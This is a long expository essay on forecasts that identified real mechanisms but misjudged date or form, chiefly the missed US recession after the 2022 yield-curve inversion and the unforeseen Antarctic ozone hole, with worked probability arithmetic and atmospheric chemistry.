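Far more forecasters made the second call, and their reasoning was simpler. Inflation in 2022 was near a forty-year high, and the Federal Reserve raised its short-term interest rate from almost zero to more than 5% in about sixteen months. When rates rise, households put off buying houses and cars, and firms shelve projects that are no longer profitable. Existing borrowers also pay more if their loans have floating rates or come up for renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Risks to the 2024 Economic Outlook*, those higher payments can put borrowers in financial trouble or lead them to spend less. Businesses then lose sales and lay off workers, who spend less in turn. The Fed wanted demand to weaken somewhat because that slows inflation, but many economists believed it could not weaken demand enough without a recession.

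The bond market seemed to agree. The yield curve shows the interest rates that the US government pays on loans of different lengths, and it normally slopes upwards because lenders want more for tying up money for longer. Roughly,

$$\text{ten-year rate} = \text{average short-term rate expected over ten years} + \text{term premium}$$

where the term premium is the extra return for holding a long bond. The curve inverts, with short-term rates above long-term ones, when investors expect short-term rates to fall by more than the premium can offset. In May 2023, according to RSM's *About that recession*, the three-month rate was 5.20% and the ten-year rate 3.45%. Suppose investors expected 5.2% for one year and 3% for the nine years after. The average is 3.2%, and a premium of about a quarter of a point gives the ten-year rate.

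Investors usually expect big rate cuts because they expect a slump, so an inverted yield curve is partly a forecast backed by investors' own money. It may also be partly a cause of the slump, because banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, and an inversion makes that less profitable. A weak point in the argument is that investors might expect cuts simply because they think inflation will go away, and the curve would then invert with no recession in view.

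The yield curve still had an impressive record. BMO's *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024) compares monthly averages of the ten-year and three-month rates, and finds that the curve inverted six to 17 months before each of the seven recessions between 1969 and the pandemic. The earlier record is somewhat weaker, with a false alarm in 1966 and no warning before the recessions of 1957 and 1960. On this measure, the curve inverted again in November 2022, which implied a recession by April 2024 at the latest.

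Forecasters differed mainly in how sure they were. In June 2022 Goldman Sachs, as Fortune (2022) reported, gave a 30% chance of a recession within a year, and a 25% chance in the second year if the first passed without one. Together these make

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

or 48% over two years, a forecast that allowed for an early recession, a late one and none at all. The yield-curve model of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the chance at 68% for April 2024, according to RSM. Bloomberg Economics went all the way. In October 2022 its model gave a 100% chance of a recession within twelve months, up from 65% in the previous update, as BNN Bloomberg's *Forecast for U.S. recession within year hits 100%* reported.

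The National's *US recession likely within next 12 months, latest forecasts show* (2022) reports that the model used 13 economic and financial indicators and put the chance of a recession at 25% within ten months and 73% within eleven. If those figures and the 100% for twelve months belong to a single distribution, there was a 75% chance that the recession would start in the eleventh or twelfth month. If it hadn't started by the end of the tenth, the chance of it starting in the eleventh would have been 48/75, or 64%. No one can date a recession that precisely from what is known about interest rates. Bloomberg's economists probably estimated each horizon separately without intending the results to fit together, but the 100% figure still ruled out the recession coming late or not at all.

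The economy grew in 2023. Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* lists other forecasts that failed, including the Mortgage Bankers Association's prediction of a recession in the first half of the year. It also describes damage from higher rates: the property market stalled, technology firms cut jobs and several banks failed that spring. So the first steps of the mechanism happened, but the damage did not spread to overall spending and employment.

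Growth then continued for years. By October 2025, three years after the curve inverted, the economy had outlasted the longest previous wait for a recession, 22 months, according to Xie's *The bond market's favorite recession signal is on the fritz*. Another trusted signal, the Sahm rule, had also failed by then. It indicates a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a point above its low of the past year, and it was triggered in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025). Growth slowed to annual rates of 0.1% and 0.2% in the first and last quarters of 2025, according to figures in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), but it recovered both times. It was 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and on 3 December the Sahm rule stood at zero, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges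 show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026).

### The case of the missing recession

Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, and Laurent Ferrara tried to explain the failure in *Missing Recessions* (2026), and Chinn summarises their findings in *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026). Like most work on the subject, theirs uses a probit model, which turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability:

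$$P(\text{recession}) = \Phi(a + b \cdot \text{spread} + c \cdot \text{short-term rate} + \dots)$$

Here the spread is the long-term rate minus the short-term one, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses the weights that best fit past recessions. Turning the probability into a yes-or-no forecast also requires a threshold, which Chinn sets at 33% or 40%.

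The failed forecasts have several possible explanations. The economy might have changed since 2020, so that weights from older data no longer apply. The term premium might have behaved differently. BMO favoured this kind of explanation, arguing that the Fed's bond purchases had held long-term rates down and made inversions more common. Investors might have expected rate cuts for reasons that the spread doesn't capture. The model might lack a measure of how indebted borrowers were. Or it might have been bad luck, since a 68% chance of a recession leaves a 32% chance of none. Bad luck is hard to rule out because the high probabilities the models gave month after month were all forecasts of the same recession, so they amount to one miss.

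Chinn and Ferrara tested the explanations by adding variables and by refitting the model to data that included the years after 2020. Including those years lowered the model's pseudo-R², a measure of how much variation it explains, from 0.33 to 0.26. Adding an estimate of the term premium hardly helped, which counts against the bond-purchase explanation. Adding the expected change in unemployment brought the estimate for 2024 below 40%, but the model then missed the recession of 2008–09.

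The debt service ratio, the share of income that households and non-financial companies spend on interest and repayments, made the big difference. Adding it raised the pseudo-R² to 0.57, and the model then caught the recessions of 1990–91 and 2008–09 without a false alarm in 2024. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, had earlier refitted the plain model to all the data with a 33% threshold. That version no longer caught the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, and it still gave a false alarm for 2024.

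The economic explanation is plausible. Higher rates hurt existing borrowers only when the rates on their loans rise, and most American mortgages have fixed rates. Millions of owners had refinanced at around 3% in 2020 and 2021, so their payments stayed the same when the Fed raised rates. If this explanation is right, the mechanism was sound, but the link between the Fed's rates and borrowers' payments was unusually weak.

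New Deal democrat (2024), in *Why has the inverted yield curve failed*, was wary of "just so" indicators that fit the past in hindsight but have neither an economic rationale nor a testable prediction. The debt service ratio has an economic rationale, and Borio and colleagues proposed it as a recession indicator in 2020, before the inversion. Chinn and Ferrara (2024), in *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables*, had already found that it often improved the fit. The best evidence in its favour is that when they fit the model only to data from before 2020, it catches the three previous recessions and still predicts none for 2024.

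What the model gave at the time is less flattering. Chinn published estimates on his blog throughout the episode, with and without the ratio.

| Estimate | Without the ratio | With the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published September 2023, for March 2024 | 68% | 45% |
| Published September 2023, for June 2024 | 79% | 65% |
| Published July 2024, for July 2024 | 60% | 20% |

The first two rows come from Econbrowser's *Recession forecasts with and without debt service ratio* (2023), and the third from its *Recession probabilities for June 2025* (2024). Anyone who trusted the better model in September 2023 would have expected a recession by the following June. Official figures for the debt service ratio ran only to March 2023, so Chinn had to estimate the next quarter, and his estimated rise from 14.9% to 15.2% accounts for much of the 65%. The 2023 version also included foreign interest rates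 and a measure of financial conditions. By July 2024 he had later figures and had fitted the model to another ten months without a recession. Including the ratio therefore made the 2023 forecast less wrong, but it did not rule out a recession until later.

Chinn's 2023 and 2024 models start in 1985, so they have only four recessions to fit, one of which was caused by a pandemic. With so few recessions and several candidate variables, one variable is likely to fit well by luck.

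Data from other countries don't settle the matter. Chen, in *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions*, fitted models for eight countries to data up to 2021 and tested them on the years since. Adding the debt service ratio improved the forecasts in five, including the United States, and worsened them in France, Germany and Japan. If the ratio were useless and each country's result were a coin toss, forecasts would improve in five or more countries about 36% of the time. The American result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because there was no recession in the test period and any variable that lowered the predicted probabilities would have improved the score. Chen's result for Germany conflicts with Chinn and Ferrara's finding that the ratio explains the false signal there as well.

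On balance, this looks like a repair, although a good one. The original claim was that an inverted yield curve signals a coming recession. The new claim is that it does so when borrowers' payments are already heavy, and the failure of the first claim is not evidence for the second. The next deep and lasting inversion will test the new claim, ideally with a published ratio and a threshold set in advance. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, evaluated forecasts up to the end of 2023 and found that the curve alone still did relatively well at longer horizons.

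### The arithmetic of an undated call

A defender of the 2022 forecasts could say that the recession is merely late. There will certainly be another one, so it matters how much credit the forecasters should get when it arrives. NBER's list has 12 peaks from November 1948 to February 2020, and about 78 years have passed since the first. If the hazard rate is constant, it is 12/78, or about 0.154 a year. The chance that at least one recession starts within *T* years is then

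$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-0.154\,T}$$

But recessions have become rarer. Sumner counts four since 1983, compared with 19 in the first 83 years of the twentieth century. Four in 44 years gives an annual hazard of 0.091.

| A recession starts within | 12 in 78 years | 4 in 44 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 14% | 9% |
| Five years | 54% | 37% |
| Ten years | 79% | 60% |

A guesser who forecasts a recession within a year would be right about one time in seven at the long-run rate, or one in eleven at the recent rate. A forecast without a date is almost sure to come true eventually. If the next recession starts in 2030, it will be very weak evidence for a call made in 2022. Even without any knowledge of interest rates, the chance of at least one recession between October 2022 and the end of 2030 was 72% at the long-run rate and 53% at the recent one.

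ECRI made its forecast easier to satisfy each time it moved the date, but the forecast still failed. By the same calculation, the chance of a recession starting between August and December 2011 was about 6% at the long-run rate. Extending the period to June 2012 raises the chance to 13%, and extending it to March 2013 raises it to 23%. A recession did begin in February 2020, but that was eight years and five months after the call, too late to count as a success for ECRI.

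The mechanism also limits how late the event can be. Higher interest rates affect borrowers' payments and spending over a year or two, perhaps three. The Fed has since cut rates and the inversion has ended, so a recession in 2030 would need some other cause. By contrast, the gap between house prices and rents that Baker described in 2002 was still there in 2006, and larger, so when prices fell they were correcting the same problem. Checking whether the stated cause is still present is a better way to tell an early forecast from a false one than counting the years that have passed. It doesn't settle how much a late event should raise belief in the mechanism, which is harder to judge because experts make excuses for missed dates.

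### The recession of 2020

The hardest case to grade is the yield curve's 2019 signal, which seemed to succeed. The ten-year rate fell below the three-month rate that spring and stayed there for most of the summer. NBER dates the next recession from February 2020, well within the usual lead time. The signal was as accurate on direction and date as it had ever been.

A virus that nobody had identified until the end of 2019 caused the recession. Bond investors in the summer of 2019 were worried about a trade war and slowing growth abroad, and they can't have known that governments would soon close shops and tell people to stay at home. The recession also differed from the kind that tight money produces. It lasted two months, the shortest on NBER's list, and service businesses such as restaurants and airlines suffered most. NBER puts the monthly peak in February 2020 but the quarterly peak in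 the last quarter of 2019, because the collapse in March was steep enough to pull down the whole first quarter.

Analysts count the 2019 inversion differently. Campbell Harvey, the Duke University economist who first identified the yield curve's predictive power in the 1980s, told Xie that it had predicted the last eight recessions and that "eight out of nine is pretty good". His count includes the 2020 recession. BMO leaves the episode out, which makes the record since 1969 seven out of eight. If the 2019 inversion was a false alarm and the pandemic recession a coincidence, the record is seven out of nine. The three success rates are 89, 88 and 78 percent, so the choice matters little for a rule of thumb.

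The 2020 recession doesn't meet the standard for vindicating the mechanism, because there is no good evidence that the stated cause produced it. Coincidence is an adequate explanation. At the long-run rate, the chance of a recession starting in any 17-month period is about 20%, so roughly one inversion in five would be followed by a recession within that time even if the yield curve contained no information.

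Calling 2019 a false alarm would also overstate the evidence. The Fed cut interest rates three times that year, and the economy was still growing at the start of 2020, so a recession might not have come without the pandemic. But the pandemic arrived before the 17 months were up, so nobody can know whether one would have. BMO's choice to leave the case out is the most defensible.

Counting 2020 as a success would also reward the wrong model. When Chinn and Ferrara fit their version with the debt service ratio to data from before 2020, it predicts no recession for that year. That is the right result for a model of how debt and interest rates cause recessions, because a virus caused this one. Scoring models only on whether a recession followed would count that result as a miss and credit the plain yield curve with a success.

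## Wrong about form: ozone loss over the poles

In 1974 two chemists correctly identified what would destroy ozone. But the largest loss came decades earlier than forecast, in a place, a season and a layer of the atmosphere that no forecast had singled out. This failure was nearly the opposite of the yield curve's 2019 signal, which had the right date but the wrong cause. Chemists write out their mechanisms reaction by reaction, which makes it possible to find the step the forecasts left out.

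### The chemistry of 1974

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put into spray cans and refrigerators. They barely dissolve in water and react with nothing in the lower atmosphere, so neither rain nor soil removes them. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued in 1974 that they must therefore drift up into the stratosphere, the layer between about 12 and 50 km, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light before it reaches the ground. Chlorine destroys it in two steps:

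$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

A chlorine atom reacts with an ozone molecule to form chlorine monoxide (ClO) and an ordinary oxygen molecule. The ClO then reacts with a loose oxygen atom to form a second oxygen molecule, which releases the chlorine atom so it can repeat the cycle. Cicerone explains in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion* that a trace of chlorine matters because of this repetition. If the cycle repeats 10,000 times before another reaction interrupts it, a substance present at one part per billion can control one present at ten parts per million.

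Chlorine is active only part of the time. It reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), and ClO reacts with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Neither product attacks ozone, but other reactions slowly release their chlorine, so chemists call them reservoirs. Ozone loss therefore depends on both the total amount of chlorine and the fraction that is active.

Molina and Rowland also warned that the effect would last well into the twenty-first century. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, Solomon explains why CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, lasts so long. Every five years, only about a tenth of the air in the lower atmosphere passes through the upper stratosphere, where most of the CFC-11 in that air breaks down. Removing most of the CFC-11 from the atmosphere therefore takes about ten of these periods, or 50 years.

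### The expected loss

Rowland (1995) recalls in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that he sent Paul Crutzen a preprint of the first paper. Crutzen soon built one of the first detailed models of the process, which predicted that ClO, and therefore ozone loss, would peak near 40 km. Balloon and ground-based measurements broadly confirmed the ClO peak within a few years.

Most ozone, though, lies between 10 and 30 km, so a large loss at 40 km would hardly thin the ozone column, the total amount of ozone between the ground and space. In a 1985 international assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues calculated in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* that if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 rate, ozone at 40 km would eventually drop by 60% to 80%, but the column would shrink by only 5% to 8% in their simpler models. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, put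 the expected global decline at about 1% per decade. Ozone varies so much naturally that scientists did not expect to detect this decline for ten years or more.

Estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing. The table compares those from the US National Academy of Sciences and its research council with those from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which repeatedly recalculated the effect of CFC emissions held at the 1974 production rate.

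| Year | National Academy | Livermore model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | | 14% |
| 1976 | 7.5% | |
| 1977 | | 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 19% |
| 1981 | | 5% |
| 1982 | About 6% | |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% | 4% |
| 1985 | | 7% |

The Academy's figures for 1976 and 1979 come from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), which adds that half of the 16.5% was expected within 30 years. Jacobs also mentions a British government report that described the significance of such estimates as doubtful. The 1982 figure comes from Cicerone's appendix to that year's Academy report, and the 1984 figure comes from Johnston and colleagues.

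Most of the swings came from new measurements of the reactions of hydroxyl (OH) and had little to do with chlorine itself. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride and converts nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, and more of it at around 25 km meant more ozone loss. The revisions mainly changed predictions for the air below 30 km. Cicerone wrote in 1982 that there was no serious doubt about a strong attack on ozone at 40 km, but little confidence about the column as a whole.

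Even the direction of change in the total ozone column was in question. Methane and carbon dioxide were also increasing, and both tend to raise ozone. Methane ties up chlorine, and carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Johnston and colleagues found that the column would grow under some combinations of gas increases. The forecast that the ozone layer would thin therefore depended on how fast the other gases accumulated, as well as on the firm claim that chlorine destroys ozone.

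Modellers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried to measure the uncertainty by running their model 329 times with reaction rates drawn at random from the ranges laboratories considered plausible. At the emission rates of the time, the average eventual ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. They then discarded the runs that disagreed with measurements of three gases at 25 km. The remaining 125 had an average loss of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The method was sensible, but the model lacked the reactions that were already destroying ozone over Antarctica, so the narrower range didn't account for them. Johnston and colleagues warned that nobody could quantify the uncertainty from unknown reactions.

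### What the British found at Halley

In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their Halley station had dropped sharply. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, the layer there in spring 1984 was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Their paper, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, criticised the habit of treating models of a single latitude, 30° north, as estimates for the whole world.

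| | Forecasts before 1985 | Antarctica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | The whole world, with more loss towards both poles in some models | Almost entirely inside the Antarctic circle of winds |
| Season | Some variation through the year | Spring, with most of the loss in September |
| Height | Mainly near 40 km | About 12 to 25 km |
| Size | A few percent of the column | About a third by 1984, and up to two-thirds by the mid-1990s |
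| Speed | About 1% per decade | A third in roughly ten years |

The entry for place needs some qualification, because newer models that included latitude did give more loss near the poles. Johnston and colleagues reported that if emissions stayed at 1980 levels, the eventual loss would be about 4% in the tropics, 9% at middle latitudes and 14% in polar regions, because depleted air sinks from 40 km near the poles in winter. But this loss would occur at both poles and take many decades. In one of these models, the south polar ozone column shrank by 2% to 3% from 1960 to 1985, about a tenth of what the British measured.

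The forecast also influenced where people looked for ozone changes. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985), a summary of research funded by CFC manufacturers, lists the Academy's recommendations from the year before, which directed the search to the upper stratosphere. NASA had satellite instruments that could observe the whole Antarctic, but contamination had degraded them. An expert panel judged them unfit to monitor the small changes that the models predicted, though even a poor instrument could detect a loss of a third.

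NASA's satellite data did show the hole. According to Bhartia and McPeters, who work at Goddard, in June 1984 their colleagues processed the data for October 1983. The software was designed for ozone columns between 200 and 650 Dobson units (about 300 is typical), and it flagged values far outside that range as unreliable. Many Antarctic readings were below 200. The team noticed within hours and compared the readings with those from the South Pole station, which were normal and about twice as high. The station's figures were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, but correct ones weren't available until October 1984. NASA scientists submitted an abstract that December and showed the first map of the hole in August 1985.

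Many textbooks instead say that NASA found the low values only after the British paper. Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in correcting this story, but an abstract from December 1984 is good evidence for their version. They also acknowledge that an opportunity was missed in October 1983, when Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three British scientists, wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings. His letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data.

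### The missing step

Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine from CFCs and thought the extreme cold made Antarctica unusually sensitive to it. They were right about both. But they thought chlorine acted mainly by changing the balance between two nitrogen oxides, and they didn't propose any reactions on clouds.

In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues suggested that the missing reactions took place on polar stratospheric clouds. The stratosphere is usually too dry for clouds, but in the Antarctic winter it gets cold enough, below about 195 kelvin (−78°C), for particles of ice and nitric acid to form. On their surfaces the two reservoirs react with each other:

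$$\text{HCl} + \text{ClONO}_2 \rightarrow \text{Cl}_2 + \text{HNO}_3$$

Chlorine leaves both inactive forms at once and becomes chlorine gas (Cl₂), which sunlight soon splits into atoms. The nitrogen ends up in nitric acid (HNO₃), some of which falls out of the stratosphere with the larger cloud particles. That leaves little nitrogen dioxide to turn ClO back into chlorine nitrate, so the chlorine stays active.

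This explains where and when the ozone loss occurs. The reactions need cold, and the chlorine gas needs sunlight to destroy ozone. Antarctica has both for a few weeks after the polar night. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, also keeps out warmer, ozone-rich air from lower latitudes. The Arctic has a vortex too, but mountains and coastlines disturb it more, so the air inside is usually warmer.

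Active chlorine could not have done the damage through the cycle of 1974, though. That cycle requires loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce at 20 km. Solomon's group first proposed a cycle involving a hydrogen compound, but it was too slow to destroy so much ozone by early spring. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina found one that was fast enough. Two ClO molecules join, and sunlight breaks the pair apart:

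$$\text{ClO} + \text{ClO} \rightarrow \text{Cl}_2\text{O}_2$$

$$\text{Cl}_2\text{O}_2 + \text{sunlight} \rightarrow 2\,\text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

Each chlorine atom then destroys another ozone molecule. The joining step requires two ClO molecules to meet, so its rate rises with the square of the ClO concentration. A hundred times as much ClO makes it ten thousand times as fast. Solomon's review attributes about 75% of the ozone removed in the hole to this cycle and about 20% to one that combines chlorine with bromine. That leaves about 5% for everything else, including the 1974 cycle.

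Scientists had known most of the relevant facts for years. Robert Falcon Scott described an iridescent cloud in his Antarctic diary in August 1911, and satellite observers reported polar stratospheric clouds in 1982. In 1978, John Noxon had found a steep drop in nitrogen dioxide towards the poles that nobody could explain. Solomon thinks chemists might have predicted the ozone hole if they had understood this drop.

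The reaction between the reservoirs wasn't new either. In 1985 Johnston and colleagues listed it among reactions that were very slow in gas but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment, and thought it might matter on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere. Block and colleagues describe an industry-funded project from the 1970s that had already tested it on walls coated with sulphuric acid, where it was too slow to matter. In 1987 two laboratories tested the reaction on ice and found that it was fast.

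### Rival explanations and the expeditions

Chlorine reactions on clouds were only one of several reasonable explanations in 1986. Some meteorologists proposed that when sunlight returned in spring, it warmed the polar air and made it rise. Air from below contains little ozone, so the ozone column would thin without any chemical destruction. Other scientists pointed to the sun, which had been very active around 1980. Solar activity produces nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, and these also destroy ozone. All three mechanisms would produce low ozone over Antarctica in spring, so more ozone readings alone would not have settled the matter, but each implied different conditions in the air.

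| Explanation | What it required | What scientists measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising air | Long-lived gases and dust moving upwards | They were moving downwards |
| Solar activity | Extra nitrogen oxides, with more loss higher up | Very low nitrogen oxides, and loss only from 12 to 25 km |
| Chlorine on clouds | Much more ClO, less HCl and low nitrogen oxides | ClO about 100 times the expected level, with HCl and nitrogen oxides both low |

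Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo Station in Antarctica in 1986. One team there measured microwave emissions from ClO and found about one part per billion at an altitude of about 20 km. The 1974 chemistry, which didn't include reactions on clouds, gave about ten parts per trillion. Another group measured a related compound, chlorine dioxide, using visible light and also found around a hundred times the expected amount. The two methods are so different that the same error is unlikely to have affected both.

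In 1987 a larger expedition flew instruments into the hole from Punta Arenas in Chile. James Anderson of Harvard had put an instrument on a high-altitude research plane to measure ClO directly as the plane flew south. On the flight of 16 September, ClO rose steeply at the edge of the hole to about one part per billion, while ozone dropped. Even small changes in ClO coincided with opposite changes in ozone.

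That famous plot isn't conclusive alone, because the plane was crossing into a separate body of air, where many things change at once. Water vapour and nitrogen compounds also fell at the boundary, and no one thought the drier air had caused the ozone loss. The order of events was better evidence. On flights in late August, ClO was already high inside the vortex while ozone was still close to normal, and the ozone then disappeared over the following weeks.

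The calculated speed of the ozone loss also roughly matches what balloons recorded. At the measured levels of ClO and bromine monoxide, the reactions destroy 0.06 to 0.1 parts per million of ozone a day near 20 km, which would remove nearly all of it in 40 to 60 days. This calculation depended on how fast pairs of ClO molecules form and break up. Those rates were uncertain in 1987, but laboratory studies confirmed them over the next few years.

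### The loss near 40 kilometres

The original forecast also came true. By the late 1990s, CFCs had destroyed about 10% of the ozone near 40 km, according to Solomon's review. The loss peaked at the height Crutzen had predicted in 1974. As modellers had predicted in 1984, it was smallest over the tropics, where rising air brings up methane that turns chlorine into hydrogen chloride. Satellites found hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride near 50 km in amounts that matched the CFCs at ground level, which ruled out volcanoes and sea salt as the main source of the chlorine.

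Scientists had expected ozone loss to appear first at around 40 km, but the Antarctic hole was clearly established before that loss was. One researcher reported a drop of nearly 9% at 40 km in 1981, using satellite data for 1971 to 1977, but there were no good measurements of the trend until the 1990s. By then, ten years had passed since the discovery of the Antarctic hole was published.

Molina told the Academy of Achievement that he and Rowland "actually did not predict that ozone would be depleted specifically over Antarctica" and had made only a very general prediction. He also argued that the research their forecast prompted allowed scientists to explain the hole within a few years. That seems right, because work on the gas-phase problem had identified the reservoir compounds and produced the measuring techniques and many of the reaction rates.

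The forecasters were right about the cause of ozone loss everywhere. They were also right about its height, pattern and rough size in the upper stratosphere, where they had been most confident. For the lower stratosphere, they wrongly assumed that their set of reactions was complete. The hole is good evidence that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, but it doesn't support the Academy's estimates of a few percent or count as a success for the models that produced them. Those estimates were lowest in 1984, by which time Halley had lost a third of its spring ozone.

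### A forecast that changed its own outcome

Like the bridge engineer's forecast, all these forecasts were conditional. They described what would happen if people went on releasing CFCs. In June 1985 manufacturers still maintained that there was time for more experiments without significant risk. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day as Anderson's flight and before the expedition had reported its findings. The treaty required them to cut CFC production by about half, and later amendments imposed a near-complete ban, which took effect in developed countries in 1996. Bhartia and McPeters note that plans to phase out these gases began before anyone had reported the hole, and that its discovery mainly helped persuade the public and politicians to accept those plans.

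The 1974 forecast therefore helped to stop the emissions on which it depended, which makes it hard to grade. The large global losses never came, and someone who looked only at the outcome might conclude that the chemists had exaggerated. But "our warning prevented it" is a convenient excuse for any failed forecast of disaster. ECRI could have used it if the Federal Reserve had cited its recession call. The excuse is credible for ozone because each link in the causal chain can be measured. Production fell, then the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere peaked and began to fall, and measurements in Antarctica had already confirmed the chemistry connecting chlorine to ozone loss.

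The size of the prevented loss can only be estimated with a model. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation of the "world avoided", in which emissions of ozone-depleting gases grow by 3% a year. Global ozone is 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below by 2065. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics gets cold enough for reactions like those in the Antarctic, and the ozone there collapses within about five years. Johnston and colleagues had also run a case with 3% growth in emissions of the two main CFCs, along with increases in methane and other gases. Their model did not include the surface reactions, and its ozone column had shrunk by 10% after 70 years and was still falling quickly. The two runs differ in other ways and end 15 years apart, but much of the difference in ozone loss probably comes from chemistry that the 1985 models lacked.

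The 67% depends heavily on the assumed growth. Johnston and colleagues wrote that estimates of long-term growth for the two main CFCs rarely exceeded 3%, so Newman's assumption was towards the high end for those two gases. Some countries would probably have restricted CFCs even without a treaty, since the United States had banned them from most spray cans in 1978. So the simulation is better evidence of the effects of unrestricted emissions than of how much the treaty achieved.

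The same mechanism implies that ozone should return as chlorine declines, so recovery is another test of it. Solomon wrote in 1999 that she expected the losses to reverse gradually during the twenty-first century. In 2025 Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues published *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* in *Nature*. They used models to work out how falling chlorine should change Antarctic ozone at each height and in each month, then looked for that pattern in satellite records from 2005 onwards. By 2018 the pattern was strong enough for them to be 95% confident that natural variation had not produced it. This pattern is much more convincing than a thicker ozone column, which could result from a few warm winters.

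The size of the hole in any one year is weaker evidence. NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration ranked the 2025 hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, but the holes from 2020 to 2023 were large and long-lasting. Weather inside the vortex, wildfire smoke and volcanic eruptions all affect the size, while chlorine falls only slightly each year. The international scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates assume that countries keep to the treaty. Some producers broke it between 2012 and 2018, and atmospheric chemists noticed because CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after they published their findings.

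## Why a sound mechanism can leave the date and form open

Baker and the ozone chemists of 1974 each identified a real cause, but Baker got the date wrong and the chemists did not predict the hole over Antarctica. Someone who knows what drives a change can still misjudge its date or form for at least five reasons, and better data help much more with some of these than with others.

### Waiting for a trigger

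The conditions for a collapse are often in place long before anything sets it off. Snow can lie on a weak layer for weeks until a skier crosses it. Suppose a forecaster knows that a collapse is ripe and that each year has a 20% chance of bringing a trigger. The chance that nothing has happened after *n* years is then

$$0.8^{\,n}$$

which falls to a half after 3.1 years and is still 11% after ten. So the median wait is about three years, but roughly one wait in ten lasts more than ten years, and another one in ten is over within six months.

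This forecaster knows everything except when the trigger will come. If she must name one year, her best choice is always the coming one, because it has a 20% chance and the year after has only 16%. If she repeats that forecast every year, she will on average be wrong four times before she is right. A higher annual chance would shorten all the waits in the same proportion, so the range would stay just as wide relative to the median.

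### Growth towards a threshold

Other changes need no trigger and happen when a growing quantity reaches a certain level. If the quantity starts at *x*₀ and grows at a steady rate *g*, it reaches the threshold *K* after

$$T = \frac{\ln(K/x_0)}{g}$$

Suppose the threshold is 1,024 times the starting level, or ten doublings. If the quantity doubles every five months, it reaches the threshold in 50 months. If it doubles every seven months, it takes 70. The difference is only two months at the first doubling, which is hard to detect in noisy data, but it grows by two months with each further doubling.

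The forecaster may also not know the threshold exactly. If her estimate of it could be off by a factor of four in either direction, the quantity needs between eight and twelve doublings to reach it.

| Doublings needed | Five months each | Seven months each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 40 months | 56 months |
| 10 | 50 months | 70 months |
| 12 | 60 months | 84 months |

The range is now 40 to 84 months, which is fairly narrow considering how little she knows about the threshold. Her highest estimate of the threshold is 16 times her lowest, but at the faster rate that difference moves the date by only 20 months. If the quantity grew by a fixed amount each month instead, the highest threshold would take about 16 times as long to reach as the lowest.

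### Arrhenius and the coal of 1896

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows how fast the driver of the change is growing. Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, assumed that it wasn't growing at all. He wanted to explain the ice ages, so in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896) he calculated how carbon dioxide affects the temperature of the ground. He found that 50% more carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3.4°C, and that a further 50% increase would add about as much again. He also quoted his colleague Arvid Högbom, a geologist, who estimated that the world burned 500 million tons of coal a year. Burning that much coal released about a thousandth as much carbon dioxide as the air already held.

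*Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) traces Arrhenius's forecast of warming from coal to a popular lecture he gave in Stockholm in February 1896, and to calculations he added when he published it. His 1896 paper doesn't include the forecast. He worked out that the sea would absorb five-sixths of any added carbon dioxide, and he looked forward to a milder climate.

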